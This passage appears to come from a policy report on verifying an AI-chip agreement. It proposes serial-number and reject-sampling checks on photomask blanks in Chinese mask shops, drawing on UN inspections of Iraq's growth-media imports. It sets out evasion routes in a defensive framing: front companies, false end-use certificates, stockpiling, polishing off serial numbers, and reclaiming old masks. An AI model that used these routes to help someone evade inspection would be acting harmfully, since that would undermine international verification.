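Random checks of the rejects could then cover the whole country. Suppose Chinese mask shops buy 190,000 blanks a year and report one in five, or 38,000, as rejects, and 216 of these are really in a hidden fab's mask shop. If inspectors picked 530 serial numbers at random from the list of rejects and asked to see the plates, they would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that was missing:

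1 − (1 − 216/38,000)^530 = 0.95.

A separate list of ArF rejects would be shorter and need even fewer checks. This is a modest amount of work for a national inspection programme, but the checks depend on the shops keeping every reject.

Front companies could still get around these checks, and Iraq used both fronts and false papers. An official instruction of January 1986 made Iraq's import agency "the civilian cover" for the research centre that later ran the weapons programme. Iraq also gave a false destination on the certificate for a fermenter it wanted for Al Hakam. Inspectors therefore couldn't rely on a certificate that names the fab where a mask will be used.

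### Stocks bought before an agreement

Reporting can't stop a state from using blanks it bought before the rules took effect. How long those blanks last depends mainly on whether they are coated with resist. Advanced masks use chemically amplified resist, in which the electron beam releases a little acid and each acid molecule triggers many reactions during baking. This makes the resist sensitive but also makes it age badly. Traces of ammonia and similar vapours neutralise the acid near the surface, and the ingredients slowly react with one another. In a cool, sealed box, a coated blank probably stays usable for several months to a year or two, though this is a rough estimate based on how these resists age, and the limit varies between products.

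The owner could use older plates by testing a few from each batch and adjusting the electron dose. A mask shop with coating equipment could also strip the old resist and apply a fresh layer, which would have to be very even and free of particles.

A blank without resist should last much longer. Quartz doesn't age noticeably, and the metal films form a thin oxide and then change very slowly in dry air. Contamination is a more likely problem, since plastic boxes give off vapours that settle on the plate. The owner can clean the plate, but cleaning may thin a phase-shift film and spoil its phase shift. Ten years of storage in clean, sealed boxes filled with dry nitrogen seems feasible, although a commercial mask shop has little reason to try it.

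A ten-year supply of blanks for the hypothetical fab would weigh about 1.1 tonnes without boxes and fit in a small room. The 1,400 to 2,160 top-grade blanks would cost 5 to 8 million dollars at 3,700 dollars each.

Shelf life made Iraq's excuse less believable, because no hospital system would buy growth medium that would expire long before anyone could use it. The shelf life of mask blanks makes an excuse for stockpiling more believable. A Chinese mask shop that bought several years' supply could say it feared export controls, and might be telling the truth.

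The best remedy is an opening declaration of stocks. The draft agreement gives countries 120 days to produce one for large groups of AI chips. Inspectors could compare a similar list of blanks with suppliers' invoices from previous years, much as the Commission discovered in 1994 a purchase made in 1988. But old invoices may not identify individual plates, and a shop could claim that it used or scrapped the missing ones years ago. At the market size estimated above, the top-grade stockpile would be less than 2 percent of one year's purchases, so a state could easily have bought it gradually over several years.

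### Diversion, old masks and domestic supply

The Iraqi case also shows how hard missing material is to trace. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives a later total of 42 tonnes of growth media imported before 1991, with about 20 tonnes missing. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. A former worker in the weapons programme told the group that about 550 kg of the medium Iraq had declared "lost", little more than one percent of the imported total, had gone into making undeclared anthrax.

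The Special Commission never completed a material balance for Iraq's biological programme, and in 1999 it reported that it had no firm figures for either side of one. It could still show that Iraq had lied, because more than 40 percent of the growth medium was missing and Iraq's explanations made no sense. A hidden fab would leave a much smaller gap, since it could run on a few percent of one mask shop's blanks. Serial numbers would help inspectors find even a gap that small, but only if the numbering starts before any blanks are diverted.

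Old masks are another source of plates. A plant can dissolve the patterned films, polish away any marks in the quartz and deposit new films. Each polish thins the plate slightly, which limits how often it can be reused, but one or two rounds should be possible. A foundry that retires 100 designs a year, each with ten immersion masks, has 1,000 plates of top-grade quartz to dispose of, several times what the hypothetical fab would need.

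Reclaiming a plate saves only the quartz, and the plant still has to coat it almost without defects. Old masks are therefore of little use to a state that can't yet make its own immersion-grade blanks. Once it can, old masks would undermine one of the more promising checks, counting the new quartz plates a blank maker buys. Inspectors would have to treat retired masks like rejects and watch the shop or fab break them. The plant might also polish off a serial number engraved on the surface, so the number should be written by laser inside the glass, away from the pattern.

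Domestic supply is the weakness that is hardest for reporting to address. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq decided in the 1990s to develop and produce its own growth medium, which could have been used for several kinds of bacteria, including anthrax. Once Chinese plants can make immersion-grade blanks, reporting will work only if China lets inspectors apply the same serial numbers and checks in those plants.
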